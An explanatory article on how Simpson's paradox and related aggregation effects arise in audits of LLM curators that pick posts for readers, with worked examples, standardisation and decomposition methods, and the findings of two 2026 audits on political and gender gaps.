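# Simpson's paradox in audits of LLM content ranking

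## What a ranking audit measures and how its results can disagree

Simpson's paradox occurs when a comparison between two groups gives one result in every part of a data set and the opposite result in the data set as a whole. For example, a hospital can have a higher survival rate than its neighbour among both mild and severe cases, but a lower rate overall, if it takes most of the severe cases. The comparisons by severity and the overall comparison are all correct, but they support opposite answers about which hospital is better.

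The same difficulty can arise when researchers audit large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, for bias in choosing what people read. Such an audit measures whether posts by one group of authors, such as women or conservatives, reach readers more often than posts by another. One group can do better than another within every topic but worse overall. It can also gain under one model and lose under another, so that an average over both shows no difference.

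### Language models as curators

An LLM curator is a large language model that chooses or orders posts for readers. Older ranking systems rely mostly on behaviour, predicting whether a user will click on or like a post. An LLM curator reads the post itself and follows an instruction in ordinary language, so a platform can ask it for informative or thought-provoking posts without first turning those words into a formula.

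The extent to which large platforms use LLMs to rank content is less clear than their announcements suggest. In October 2025, Elon Musk said that X, formerly Twitter, would hand its whole ranking system to Grok, the model made by his company xAI. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an audit of LLM curators from April 2026, reports that Grok was already ranking both of X's main feeds by November. But in the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a "Grok-based transformer model", which borrows the network design of an early Grok and adapts it to recommendation. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a report on the January release, the model uses a user's record of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely that user is to engage with each post, which is very different from a chatbot reading posts and picking the good ones.

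The code X released in August 2026 included the working weights for each kind of reaction, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes, which Musk said would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from the German media-research institute Leibniz-HBI, had cautioned that partial publication leaves Grok's role in ordering the main feed unclear.

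Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, uses a language model more openly. In March 2026 it unveiled Attie, a separate app that runs on Anthropic's Claude and was at first open by invitation only, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). Users describe the posts they want to see and, according to Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant*, a coding agent builds a matching feed. If that is right, Claude builds the feed but need not read a hundred posts and choose ten. By October Attie could also make polls, quizzes and small games, though Mitchell (2026), in *Bluesky’s Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*, still called it experimental. Instagram made a smaller change in December 2025, when it began letting users adjust which videos the app recommends through an AI summary of their apparent interests.

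The audits test how LLMs rank content, a task that platforms are moving towards giving them. They do not measure the feeds that people see on X or Bluesky.

### The hundred-post test

Two 2026 audits by the same four researchers use nearly the same test. *Polarization by Default* came first, and *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) followed in November.

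The researchers first collect real posts and label each author by group, such as gender or political leaning. They then give a model 100 numbered posts and ask for the numbers of the best ten. The first line of the prompt sets what "best" means, and the rest stays the same. One version says only "Rank these posts"; others ask for posts that would be popular, engaging, informative or controversial, or that would interest a general audience. After 100 trials with one model and one wording, the model has received 10,000 posts and picked 1,000, and the researchers can compare the authors whose posts it picked with all the authors whose posts it received.

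The November audit used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, politics and six other attributes in a YouGov survey. Pagan and colleagues sorted the posts by date and split them into 100 lists of 100, so each list covered a short period. They gave the lists to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using six prompt wordings and five amounts of background information, from the post's text alone up to the author's survey answers, for a total of 90 combinations. Every combination used the same lists, so a difference between two models cannot come from one of them receiving better posts.

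The test can isolate the model's own pattern of choice, but it leaves out personalisation, browsing history and feedback from what readers did last time, a limitation that Pagan and colleagues acknowledge. In a working feed, any of these factors could enlarge a gap or cancel it.

### Shares, rates and gaps

The candidate pool is all the posts from which the curator chooses. A list is one trial, in which the curator here sees 100 posts and picks ten. The pool in the November audit was 10,000 posts. A stratum is any subset within which an auditor compares the groups. Topics are the obvious strata, but a single list or a type of user can also be one.

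Take one invented list, with 75 posts by group A and 25 by group B, on two topics.

| Topic | A: shown | A: picked | B: shown | B: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 25 | 4 (16%) | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Daily life | 50 | 2 (4%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Both topics | 75 | 6 (8%) | 25 | 4 (16%) |

The percentages in the table are selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of its posts that the curator selected divided by the number of its posts that the curator saw. The bottom row gives the pooled rates, calculated across all topics. A group's share is instead the fraction of a set of posts that comes from that group. B's share of the pool is 25% and its share of the top ten is 40%.

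The representation gap is a group's share of the selected posts minus its share of a comparison set. B makes up 40% of the selected posts and 25% of the pool, so its gap relative to the pool is +15 percentage points, and A's is −15.

The two audits use different comparison sets. The April audit subtracts a group's share of the whole pool, while the November audit subtracts its share of the posts that the model saw and passed over. In the invented list, the curator passed over 90 posts, 21 of them by B, so B's share of the rejects is 23.3% and its gap on the November measure is +16.7 points, from the same ten choices. Whenever a curator takes one post in ten, the gap against the rejects equals the gap against the pool divided by 0.9, so November's figures are about 11% larger than April's would be for identical behaviour. Anyone comparing the two audits should make this small correction.

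A group's selection rate is also related to its gap. Because the curator always selects 10% of the pool, a group's selection rate is 10% multiplied by its share of the top ten and divided by its share of the pool. For B that gives 10% × 40/25 = 16%, as in the table. The same gap can therefore affect authors' chances of selection very differently. A gap of +5 points doubles the selection rate of a group that wrote 5% of the pool, from 10% to 20%, but raises the rate of a group that wrote half the pool only from 10% to 11%.

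In this list, B leads within both topics and overall, but in other lists the within-topic and overall results can differ.

### Berkeley, 1973

The standard example of disagreement comes from university admissions. For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible, but found a statistically significant bias against women in only four of the 85 departments, and against men in six. After they adjusted for which departments people applied to, women had a small but significant advantage.

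The six largest departments show how this happened.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Departments A and B admitted nearly two-thirds of their applicants. About half of the men applied there, but only 7% of the women did. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. If men and women had each applied to the six departments in the same proportions as all applicants combined, the rates in the table would have given overall admission rates of about 43% for women and 39% for men. These are standardised rates, the rates each group would have if every group had the same mix of strata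 (here, departments).

Berkeley is a loose case of the paradox, since men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E. Departments A, B, D and F form a strict case. Women had the higher rate in each, but across all four the university admitted about 47% of the men and 31% of the women. These four were chosen after seeing the results, so they are not a sound basis for judging the university. Udny Yule described such effects in 1903, and the paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who described them in a 1951 paper.

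In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) use the Berkeley figures as a warning about group fairness measures, which compare average outcomes between groups. The representation gap is one of these measures. Drawing on earlier work by Wachter and colleagues, they argue that the level at which someone aggregates the data can influence the conclusion. They do not say that the departmental figures are right and the overall figures wrong.

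In ranking, posts correspond to applicants, topics to departments and selection to admission. If B's authors write mostly about daily life and the curator mostly picks news, B's posts can have the higher selection rate within both topics and still have the lower rate overall. The parallel is imperfect because Berkeley's departments made their own decisions, so it was natural to look for a department responsible for the gap. An LLM curator makes one choice over the whole list, with all topics competing for the same ten places, and the auditor adds the topic labels.

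### Four disagreements

"The overall figure misleads" can mean at least four things, and only the second is Simpson's paradox proper.

1. A base-rate effect: the top ten holds more posts from A although B has the higher selection rate, simply because A wrote more of the pool, as right-leaning authors did in the April audit.
2. A reversal: one group has the higher selection rate in every stratum, and the other has the higher pooled rate.
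3. A cancellation: effects of opposite sign in different strata average out to about zero.
4. An averaging difference: the mean of the rates in each list, or for each user, differs from the rate over all posts together.

The invented list already contains the first of these. A has six of the ten places but half of B's selection rate. The share of places measures what readers see, and the selection rate measures an author's chances of being selected. No strata are involved, so splitting the data by topic would not explain the difference.

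To demonstrate a reversal, an auditor needs counts of shown and selected posts by group within each stratum. Neither of the 2026 audits publishes those counts by topic, so neither demonstrates one.

The third, cancellation, is easier to find. In November, Pagan and colleagues found that when the models saw only the text of the posts, Claude and Google's Gemini were somewhat more likely to pick men's posts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was slightly more likely to pick women's. The average gap across the three models is therefore smaller than the gap for some of them. Cancellation does not require the groups to write about different things. Unlike a reversal, it can happen when every stratum has exactly the same mix of authors.

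The fourth comes from giving small lists of a group's posts the same weight as large ones. Suppose the curator picks 1 of B's 2 posts in one list and 4 of B's 40 in another. B's rates are 50% and 10%, which average to 30%, but over both lists the curator picked 5 of B's 42 posts, or 12%. This problem doesn't affect the representation gap in the hundred-post test, because every list has 100 posts and ten picks, so the average of the gaps in each list equals the gap over the whole pool. In a working feed, where one user sees thirty posts a day and another three thousand, the average gap and the pooled gap can differ.

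## How a pooled rate can reverse every subgroup rate

Suppose an LLM curator sees 10,000 posts and selects 1,000 of them. Two groups of authors, R and L, wrote 5,000 posts each. R mostly posts about the news, and L mostly posts diaries.

| Topic | R: shown | R: picked | L: shown | L: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4,000 | 720 (18%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Diaries | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) |
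| Both topics | 5,000 | 730 (14.6%) | 5,000 | 270 (5.4%) |

These invented numbers show a full reversal, since L has the higher selection rate in both topics but R has the higher pooled rate, by 9.2 percentage points. A real audit would have to check that R's ten diary picks were not due to chance.

### The pooled rate as a weighted average

The simple average of R's two topic rates is 9.5%. R's pooled rate is much higher because four-fifths of R's posts are about news, so the news rate counts four times as much as the diary rate. For L, the diary rate counts four times as much as the news rate.

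R: (0.8 × 18%) + (0.2 × 1%) = 14.6%

L: (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 1.75%) = 5.4%

The same formula works for any number of topics. Let p be R's selection rate in a topic and u the fraction of R's posts that are on that topic, and let q and v be the same two quantities for L. Then, adding up over the topics (which is what the sign Σ means),

R's pooled rate = Σ u × p

L's pooled rate = Σ v × q

If the two groups had the same topic mix, u would equal v in every topic, and R's pooled rate minus L's would be Σ u × (p − q). Since L leads in every topic, p − q is always negative and so is the sum, which makes a reversal impossible. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits this explanation to a 1972 paper by Colin Blyth. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call a comparison of two pooled rates fair only if both use the same weights. A reversal proves that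 the weights differ, but they can also differ without one, because unequal mixes can widen or narrow a gap without changing its direction.

A reversal requires different selection rates across topics as well as unequal topic mixes. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the rates that go into it, so R can lead overall only if R's best topic rate is above L's worst. In the example, these rates are 18% and 1.75%. If R's rates were 9% and 10%, and L's were 11% and 12%, no topic mix could put R ahead. Gong and Meng give this condition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) adds that whenever the rates overlap in this way, some mix of topics will produce a reversal.

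A small difference in topic mix is enough to reverse the pooled comparison, because the curator picks news posts more than eleven times as often as diaries, while L's lead within each topic is only a percentage point or two. If the four topic rates stay the same and news remains 20% of L's posts, R's pooled rate overtakes L's once news makes up about 26% of R's posts.

In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained a reversal. That rate may not apply to ranking audits, because their tables are not random. A curator that ranks posts by their content will tend to favour some topics heavily, and groups of authors often write about different topics.

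Complete reversals occur in real data. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes a 1986 comparison of Sweden and Costa Rica by the demographer Joel Cohen. Sweden had the lower death rate in every age group but the higher one overall, at 9.29 deaths per thousand people against 8.12. Half of Costa Ricans were under 20, and young people rarely die. Age has the same role here as topic does in the example.

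### Giving both groups the same mix

Standardised rates, such as those for Berkeley, are the remedy. The method dates from the 1840s. In December 1843, Chadwick told the Statistical Society of London that the health of districts could be compared by average age at death. The actuary Neison objected that no two districts have the same mix of ages. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014), Neison worked out the method over Christmas and presented it in January.

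To standardise R's and L's rates, an auditor replaces both u and v with a single set of weights. With equal weights for the two topics, R's standardised rate is (18% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 9.5%, and L's is (20% + 1.75%) ÷ 2 = 10.9%. L's rate is now higher, as it is within each topic. The auditor could also use either group's topic mix as the standard.

| Mix applied to both groups | R | L | L's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
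| R's mix (80% news) | 14.6% | 16.4% | 1.8 points |
| Equal weights (50% news) | 9.5% | 10.9% | 1.4 points |
| L's mix (20% news) | 4.4% | 5.4% | 1.0 point |

Standardised rates vary a great deal with the topic mix used as the standard, so a rate means little unless the auditor states that mix. L's lead varies much less, and no mix can reverse it here because L leads in both topics.

Equal weights match the candidate pool in this example, which holds 5,000 posts on each topic, but in a real audit they usually won't. Pagan and colleagues sorted the posts in their November audit into 18 topic classes, and equal weights would give the rarest class as much influence as the most common. Weighting topics by their share of the pool avoids that. It also makes the resulting rates easier to interpret, as estimates of how each group would fare if its authors wrote about each topic in the same proportion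 as the whole pool.

Even then, a standardised rate only reweights the observed topic rates. If R and L really had the same topic mix, the curator would be choosing from a different set of posts for the same 1,000 places, and its topic rates would probably change. With 5,000 posts each, the equal-weight rates of 9.5% and 10.9% would give about 1,019 selections in total, more than the 1,000 places available.

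Indirect standardisation does the reverse, keeping each group's own topic mix and applying a common set of rates. The curator picked 18.4% of all news posts and 1.6% of all diaries. At those rates, the expected number of selections would be 752 for R and 248 for L. R actually got 730, or 3% fewer, and L got 270, or 9% more. The auditor needs each group's topic mix and total number of selections, but not a breakdown of those selections by topic. But each group's ratio of actual to expected selections depends on its own mix, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. Keiding and Clayton recount that in 1934 the statistician Udny Yule judged the method to be "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

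Keiding and Clayton also reproduce an early example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who found that 341 Danish doctors in his records had died between 1815 and 1870. National death rates for men of the same ages predicted 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But most of the doctors lived in towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours.

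### Splitting the gap in two

Standardisation takes the topic mix out of the comparison. Often an auditor also wants to know how much the mix contributed. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that divides the gap between two pooled rates into a part due to different rates and a part due to different mixes. In the notation above,

gap = Σ (p − q) × (u + v)/2 + Σ (u − v) × (p + q)/2

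The first sum is the within-topic part. It takes R's lead or deficit in each topic and weights it by the average of the two groups' mixes, which here is one half for each topic:

(18 − 20) × 0.5 + (1 − 1.75) × 0.5 = −1.4 points

The other sum is the topic-mix part. It takes the difference between the groups' mixes and weights it by the average selection rate in each topic:

(0.8 − 0.2) × 19 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 1.375 = +10.6 points

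R's 9.2-point lead is the sum of two effects. R gains 10.6 points from writing mostly about the topic the curator prefers, and loses 1.4 points because the curator picks L's posts slightly more often within each topic.

The averages in Kitagawa's formula are a convention. An auditor could instead weight the within-topic differences by L's mix alone, which gives −1.0 for the within-topic part and +10.2 for the mix, or by R's mix alone, which gives −1.75 and +10.95. Some researchers prefer to add a third part, an interaction term for the combined effect of rates and mix changing at once. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) does this for labour-market data. Starting from L's mix and rates, this method gives −1.0 for the within-topic part, +10.95 for the mix and −0.75 for the interaction. Kitagawa's formula splits the interaction equally between the other two parts.

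Economists usually do the same job with a regression-based method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. If the regression has a separate indicator for every topic, the "explained" part of the decomposition corresponds closely to Kitagawa's mix part. The term "explained" can mislead, because it means only that the groups differ in a variable the analyst measured. It does not settle whether topic should be held fixed.

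This method takes one group as the reference, so the answer can depend on which group the analyst picks. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested how often this choice changes the conclusion as well as the size of the numbers. They split the gap in hospital deaths between men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. Changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so many of the reversals could have been noise. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. The men's condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of that gap with women as the reference, but −0.7 points,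 not distinguishable from zero, with men as the reference. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

In a full reversal, L leads R in every topic, so the within-topic part favours L under any weights, and the mix part must be larger than the whole gap. When each group leads in some topic, the sign of the within-topic part can depend on the weights. For example, if 20 of R's picks moved from news to diaries, R's rates would become 17.5% in news and 3% in diaries. The pooled rates would still be 14.6% for R and 5.4% for L, but R would now lead in diaries. The within-topic part would be −1.75 points with R's mix and +0.5 points with L's. An auditor who reported only one of these could say either that the curator favours L within topics or that it favours R.

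### The odds ratio

Many studies report an odds ratio instead of a difference between rates. The odds of selection are the number of posts the curator picked divided by the number it passed over. In news, the odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25, for L and 720 to 3,280, or 0.22, for R. The odds ratio of L to R is therefore 1.14, and a value above 1 means that L does better. In diaries, the odds ratio is 1.76. If the auditor pools the topics, the crude odds ratio is 0.33, which makes L look far worse.

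In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel proposed a way of combining the odds ratios from several strata into one. For each topic, let a and b be the numbers of L's posts that the curator picked and passed over, let c and d be the same numbers for R, and let n be the total number of posts. The topic's own odds ratio is ad/bc, and the combined one is

Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio = Σ (ad/n) ÷ Σ (bc/n)

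Both topics have 5,000 posts, so n cancels out:

(200 × 3,280 + 70 × 990) ÷ (800 × 720 + 3,930 × 10) = 1.18

So L's odds of selection are about 18% higher than R's once the comparison stays within topics. The direction agrees with the standardised rates.

The combined odds ratio of 1.18 is a weighted average of the odds ratios for news (1.14) and diaries (1.76). Each topic's weight is bc/n, which gives news 94% of the total and diaries 6%, although each topic has half the posts. Mantel and Haenszel wanted a method that gave more weight to strata with more information, and a topic with 920 selections provides much more than one with 80. Keiding and Clayton conclude that the result is useful only if the odds ratios are roughly the same in every stratum. Here they differ, and the combined figure mostly describes news.

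### Lists of a fixed length

All the reversals so far depend on strata with different selection rates. In the hundred-post test, each list has an overall selection rate of exactly 10%, so the lists can't differ in that way.

Suppose that every post in every list belongs to group A or group B. Each list's overall rate of 10% is then a weighted average of A's rate and B's rate in that list, so if A leads, its rate must be above 10% and B's must be below 10%. If A leads in every list, its pooled rate is a weighted average of rates above 10%, so it is also above 10%. B's pooled rate is below 10% for the same reason. A therefore leads in the pool, even if some lists consist almost entirely of A's posts and others almost entirely of B's.

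The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a design "column-uniform" if the proportion of successes to failures is the same in every subpopulation, and notes that such designs rule out reversals. Topics do not meet this condition. In the example, the curator picked 18.4% of news posts and 1.6% of diaries, so R's pick rate in news could be lower than L's and still be far above 10%.

With only ten picks per list, one group will rarely lead in all 100 lists, so the result is more useful for larger blocks. Any block of whole lists, such as all the lists from one week or all the trials with one model or prompt wording, also has a selection rate of 10%. If every post belongs to one of two groups, pooling over weeks, models or wordings can't reverse a lead that one group holds in every block. Only strata that divide the posts within a list, such as topic or post length, can produce a reversal.

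The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third group. In this example, ten posts are picked from each of two 100-post lists, and C stands for authors whose leaning is unknown.

| | A: shown | A: picked | B: shown | B: picked | C: shown | C: picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 60 | 8 (13.3%) | 30 | 0 (0%) |
| List 2 | 60 | 4 (6.7%) | 10 | 0 (0%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Both lists | 70 | 6 (8.6%) | 70 | 8 (11.4%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |

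A has a higher selection rate than B in each list, but B has the higher rate when an auditor pools the lists. In list 1 the curator takes nothing from C, which leaves all ten places to A and B. In list 2 the curator takes six posts from C, which leaves only four places. Pooling reverses the order because most of B's posts are in list 1 and most of A's are in list 2. C has the same number of posts in both lists, so an auditor who only counted the unknown authors in each list would see nothing unusual.

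Pagan and colleagues report that right-leaning authors were the largest political group in the April audit, with 43.4% of the pool. Left-leaning authors must have had a smaller share, so at least 13% of the posts came from people in neither group. The gender comparison also has a third group, authors whose gender is unknown, and the curators over-represented them by 1.3 points on average. Comparing left with right, or men with women, therefore lacks the guarantee, though this doesn't mean a reversal occurred. An auditor can restore the guarantee by comparing left-leaning authors with everyone else, since those two groups together fill every list.

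In the November audit, every combination of settings used the same lists, so every group had the same mix of models and wordings. Pooling over the combinations therefore can't create a reversal between any two groups, whatever a third group's results are.

### Weaker forms of the paradox

Statisticians have named several effects that resemble a reversal, and some use "Simpson's paradox" for all of them. The three cases below keep R and L's posts the same as in the first example, and the curator picks the same number of posts from each topic as in that example. Only the split of those picks between the groups changes.

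| Case | News: R, L | Diaries: R, L | Pooled: R, L | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 18%, 20% | 1%, 1.75% | 14.6%, 5.4% | 9.2 points |
| Yule's association paradox | 18.4%, 18.4% | 1.6%, 1.6% | 15.0%, 5.0% | 10.1 points |
| Amalgamation paradox only | 18.6%, 17.6% | 2.4%, 1.4% | 15.4%, 4.6% | 10.7 points |

In the middle case the curator treats the two groups identically within each topic, and the whole pooled gap comes from the topic mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this Yule's association paradox. In the last case R leads by one point in each topic and by 10.7 points overall. *The Amalgamation and Geometry of Two-by-Two Contingency Tables* (Good and Mittal, 1987) introduced the term "amalgamation paradox" for a pooled association that lies outside the range of the associations in the separate tables. An auditor who held topic fixed in the last case would see the gap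 shrink to one point without changing sign, which is called attenuation.

The pooled gaps in the three cases are within 1.5 points of one another, although within topics the curator favours L in one case, neither group in another and R in the last. An auditor who sees only a pooled gap of about ten points therefore can't tell which group, if either, the curator favours within topics.

"Reversal" has a looser meaning in the literature than it does here. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) allows ties either in the pool or in the strata, so it counts Yule's paradox as a type of reversal. Simpson's 1951 example is a reversal only in this looser sense, because the treatment helps both men and women but the pooled recovery rate is 50% with or without it. The paper also describes the amalgamation paradox as a special case of reversal,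 but the definitions imply that reversal is a special case of the amalgamation paradox. If one group leads in every stratum and the other leads in the pool, the pooled gap is outside the range of the separate gaps, which makes every reversal an amalgamation paradox. The last row of the table shows an amalgamation paradox that is not a reversal.

*Odds are the sign is right* (2023) uses another classification that better suits real data, where one group seldom leads in every subgroup. In a strong Simpson's paradox, every subgroup goes against the pooled result, while in a weak one only some do. Between the two is an "adjusted risk difference reversal", in which the standardised difference has the opposite sign to the pooled one. The six Berkeley departments fit this middle category because women had the higher standardised rate but did not lead in every department.

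Whether an amalgamation paradox occurs can also depend on the measure. When both groups have the same mix of topics, the pooled difference between their selection rates always lies within the range of the topic differences, but the pooled odds ratio can fall outside the range of the topic odds ratios. Suppose that each group has half its posts in each of two topics, and that R's selection rates are 20% and 1% while L's are 33.3% and 2%. L's odds of selection are about twice R's in both topics, but the pooled odds ratio is only 1.83. Because the topic mixes are identical, this drop is due entirely to the arithmetic of odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a more extreme example by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which pooling halves an odds ratio that is the same in every subgroup.

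With fixed-length lists, pooling can change the size of a difference in rates but not its direction. Suppose that two lists have 100 posts each. A has 10 posts in the first list and 90 in the second, and B has the rest. The curator picks two of A's posts and eight of B's from the first list, and ten of A's and none of B's from the second. A leads by 11.1 percentage points in each list, but the pooled rates are 12% and 8%, a lead of only 4 points.

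The representation gap, which is A's share of the picks minus its share of the posts, is 10 points in each list and in the two lists combined. With fixed-length lists, this gap equals an association measure that Yule devised in 1903, divided by the fraction of posts selected. Of the six measures that the Stanford Encyclopedia compares, only Yule's is guaranteed to avoid the amalgamation paradox when the selection fraction is fixed.

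## The case for reporting the pooled rate

In the news-and-diaries example, L has the higher selection rate in both topics, but the curator picks 730 of R's posts and only 270 of L's. An auditor who reported only standardised rates would conclude that the curator slightly favours L, and would leave out that the curator is 2.7 times as likely to pick a post by R as one by L.

The argument for the pooled rate is that it describes what authors and readers actually experience. Authors gain or lose an audience for the posts they wrote, whatever would have happened if they had written about other things. Readers see the posts in the top ten, and nothing in their feed corresponds to a standardised rate. If auditors are worried that some people are heard less than others, they should measure total visibility.

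### Topic preference as part of the curator's behaviour

An auditor who adjusts for topic takes as given the curator's preference among topics, which comes from the model's training and instructions and can be very strong. In the April audit's Twitter/X data, 41.2% of the posts were about news and social concern, and 29.1% were about diaries and daily life. When the prompt said only "Rank these posts", news made up 76.6% of the picks and diaries 5.5%, on average across the three models. When the prompt asked for popular posts, news fell to 32.0% of the picks and diaries rose to 30.1%. Pagan and colleagues conclude that a model's default behaviour is a form of editorial choice. If one group of authors writes more about news than another, this choice shifts visibility from one group to the other.

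In research on discrimination, the mistake of adjusting away the effect being tested is called included-variable bias, a term that *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) takes from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Ayres's example is the 1971 US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer of its black employees eligible. The Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and held it unlawful. Comparing only black and white workers with the same schooling would probably have shown a smaller gap in promotion rates. But that would have been no defence, because the comparison left out the effect of the diploma rule, which the Court had to judge.

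Jung and colleagues give redlining as a more extreme case. Lenders denied mortgages to people in minority neighbourhoods, so an analysis that held neighbourhood fixed would find no racial discrimination. The argument for pooling is that topic can work the same way in a ranking audit. A curator that rarely picks posts about daily life disadvantages whoever writes them, even if it treats every group equally within that topic.

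The problem is worse in the April audit because the models saw only the text of the posts, so any political gap must have come from something in the text. That could be the topic, the tone, the vocabulary or the politicians an author mentions. An auditor who held all of these fixed would be comparing nearly identical posts and would find almost no gap, however lopsided the top ten was.

The choice of adjustments can greatly change the measured disparity. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. This disparity was substantially larger than the one found by a standard regression that adjusted for every recorded variable.

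Jung and colleagues do not recommend raw rates, however. They adjust only for the estimated chance that a search would find a weapon, because that is the purpose of the search. They also warn that leaving out a relevant factor can create a false appearance of discrimination. The equivalent in a ranking audit would be to compare posts that serve the prompt's purpose equally well. An auditor could try this for a prompt that asks for popular posts, perhaps using like counts, but it is hard to see what to measure for "Rank these posts". The pooled rate has the practical advantage that an auditor can calculate it without deciding which features of a post are legitimate reasons to pick it.

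### Equal exposure in ranking research

Research on fair ranking has a measure that closely matches this view. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, look at how much exposure each item gets from its position in a list. A ranking meets their demographic parity condition if the average exposure is the same in both groups:

Exposure(G₀) = Exposure(G₁)

The formula has no term for topic, quality or relevance. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (2021) restates the condition to cover any number of groups, requiring each group's average exposure to equal the average for all groups together.

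The hundred-post test is a simple case of this. If each picked post counts as one unit of exposure and each rejected post as zero, a group's average exposure is its pooled selection rate. The average over all posts is always 10%, so demographic parity requires every group to have a selection rate of 10%. A group has that rate exactly when its share of the picks equals its share of the pool, so the representation gap measures the distance from parity.

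This version ignores the order of the ten picks, which matters if readers pay more attention to the top of a list. Suppose attention falls in equal steps from ten units for the first post to one unit for the tenth. Groups A and B wrote 50 posts each and have five picks each, but A's picks fill the first five places. Their selection rates are equal, but A gets 40 units of attention and B gets 15. The April prompt asked for the picks in order of relevance, so an auditor could calculate this kind of exposure from the same answers.

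Demographic parity is a demanding standard if an auditor treats it as a target. Singh and Joachims note that it can make a ranking much less useful when the two groups differ greatly in relevance. They also define an alternative, in which a group's average exposure is proportional to its average usefulness to readers. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, associates demographic parity with the view that the groups are equal in true merit or effort and that measured scores reflect it poorly. Someone who trusts the scores has less reason to want parity. But according to the survey, the alternative can push down a high-scoring individual from a low-scoring group because it works with group averages.

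An auditor can report how far a ranking is from parity without claiming that a curator ought to reach parity. The case for the pooled rate depends only on the weaker claim that people should know how visibility is distributed before they argue about whether that distribution is justified.

### The April 2026 audit

The April audit reports its political results as gaps against the pool. Pagan and colleagues gave posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o Mini, using six prompt wordings. They cut each post to 200 characters to keep the prompts to a manageable length. The model versions dated from December 2025 to January 2026.

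The audit used 100 lists in each of 54 conditions (three platforms, three models and six wordings), for a total of 5,400 lists. The models picked 54,000 posts from these lists. Pagan and colleagues report 540,000 selections, but that is the number of posts shown, including repeats. The Twitter/X part had 1,800 lists and 18,000 picks.

The political results cover only Twitter/X, because only that data included profile descriptions, from which two other language models inferred the authors' politics. Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the pool and gained 9.0 points on average across models and wordings. Right-leaning authors wrote 43.4% and lost 4.2 points, and authors whose leaning was unknown lost 5.0. All three models favoured left-leaning authors, and Claude disfavoured right-leaning authors most strongly. The gender gaps were smaller and differed in direction between models.

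The political gap depended heavily on the prompt. For each wording, the table gives one of the averages that Pagan and colleagues highlight, along with the share of picks and the selection rate it implies.

| Wording | Group | Gap | Share of picks | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Left | +16.7 points | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| Neutral ("Rank these posts") | Left | +14.4 points | 32.3% | 18.0% |
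| Popular | Left | −0.1 points | 17.8% | 9.9% |
| Informative | Right | −12.4 points | 31.0% | 7.1% |
| General audience | Right | −10.5 points | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Engaging | Right | +3.6 points | 47.0% | 10.8% |

Under the controversial wording, the left-leaning gain was 18.4 points for Claude, 16.4 for Gemini and 15.5 for GPT-4o Mini. The wording mattered much more than the choice among these three models. An operator that asked for popular posts would have removed almost all of the left-leaning advantage, while one that gave no goal would have kept most of it.

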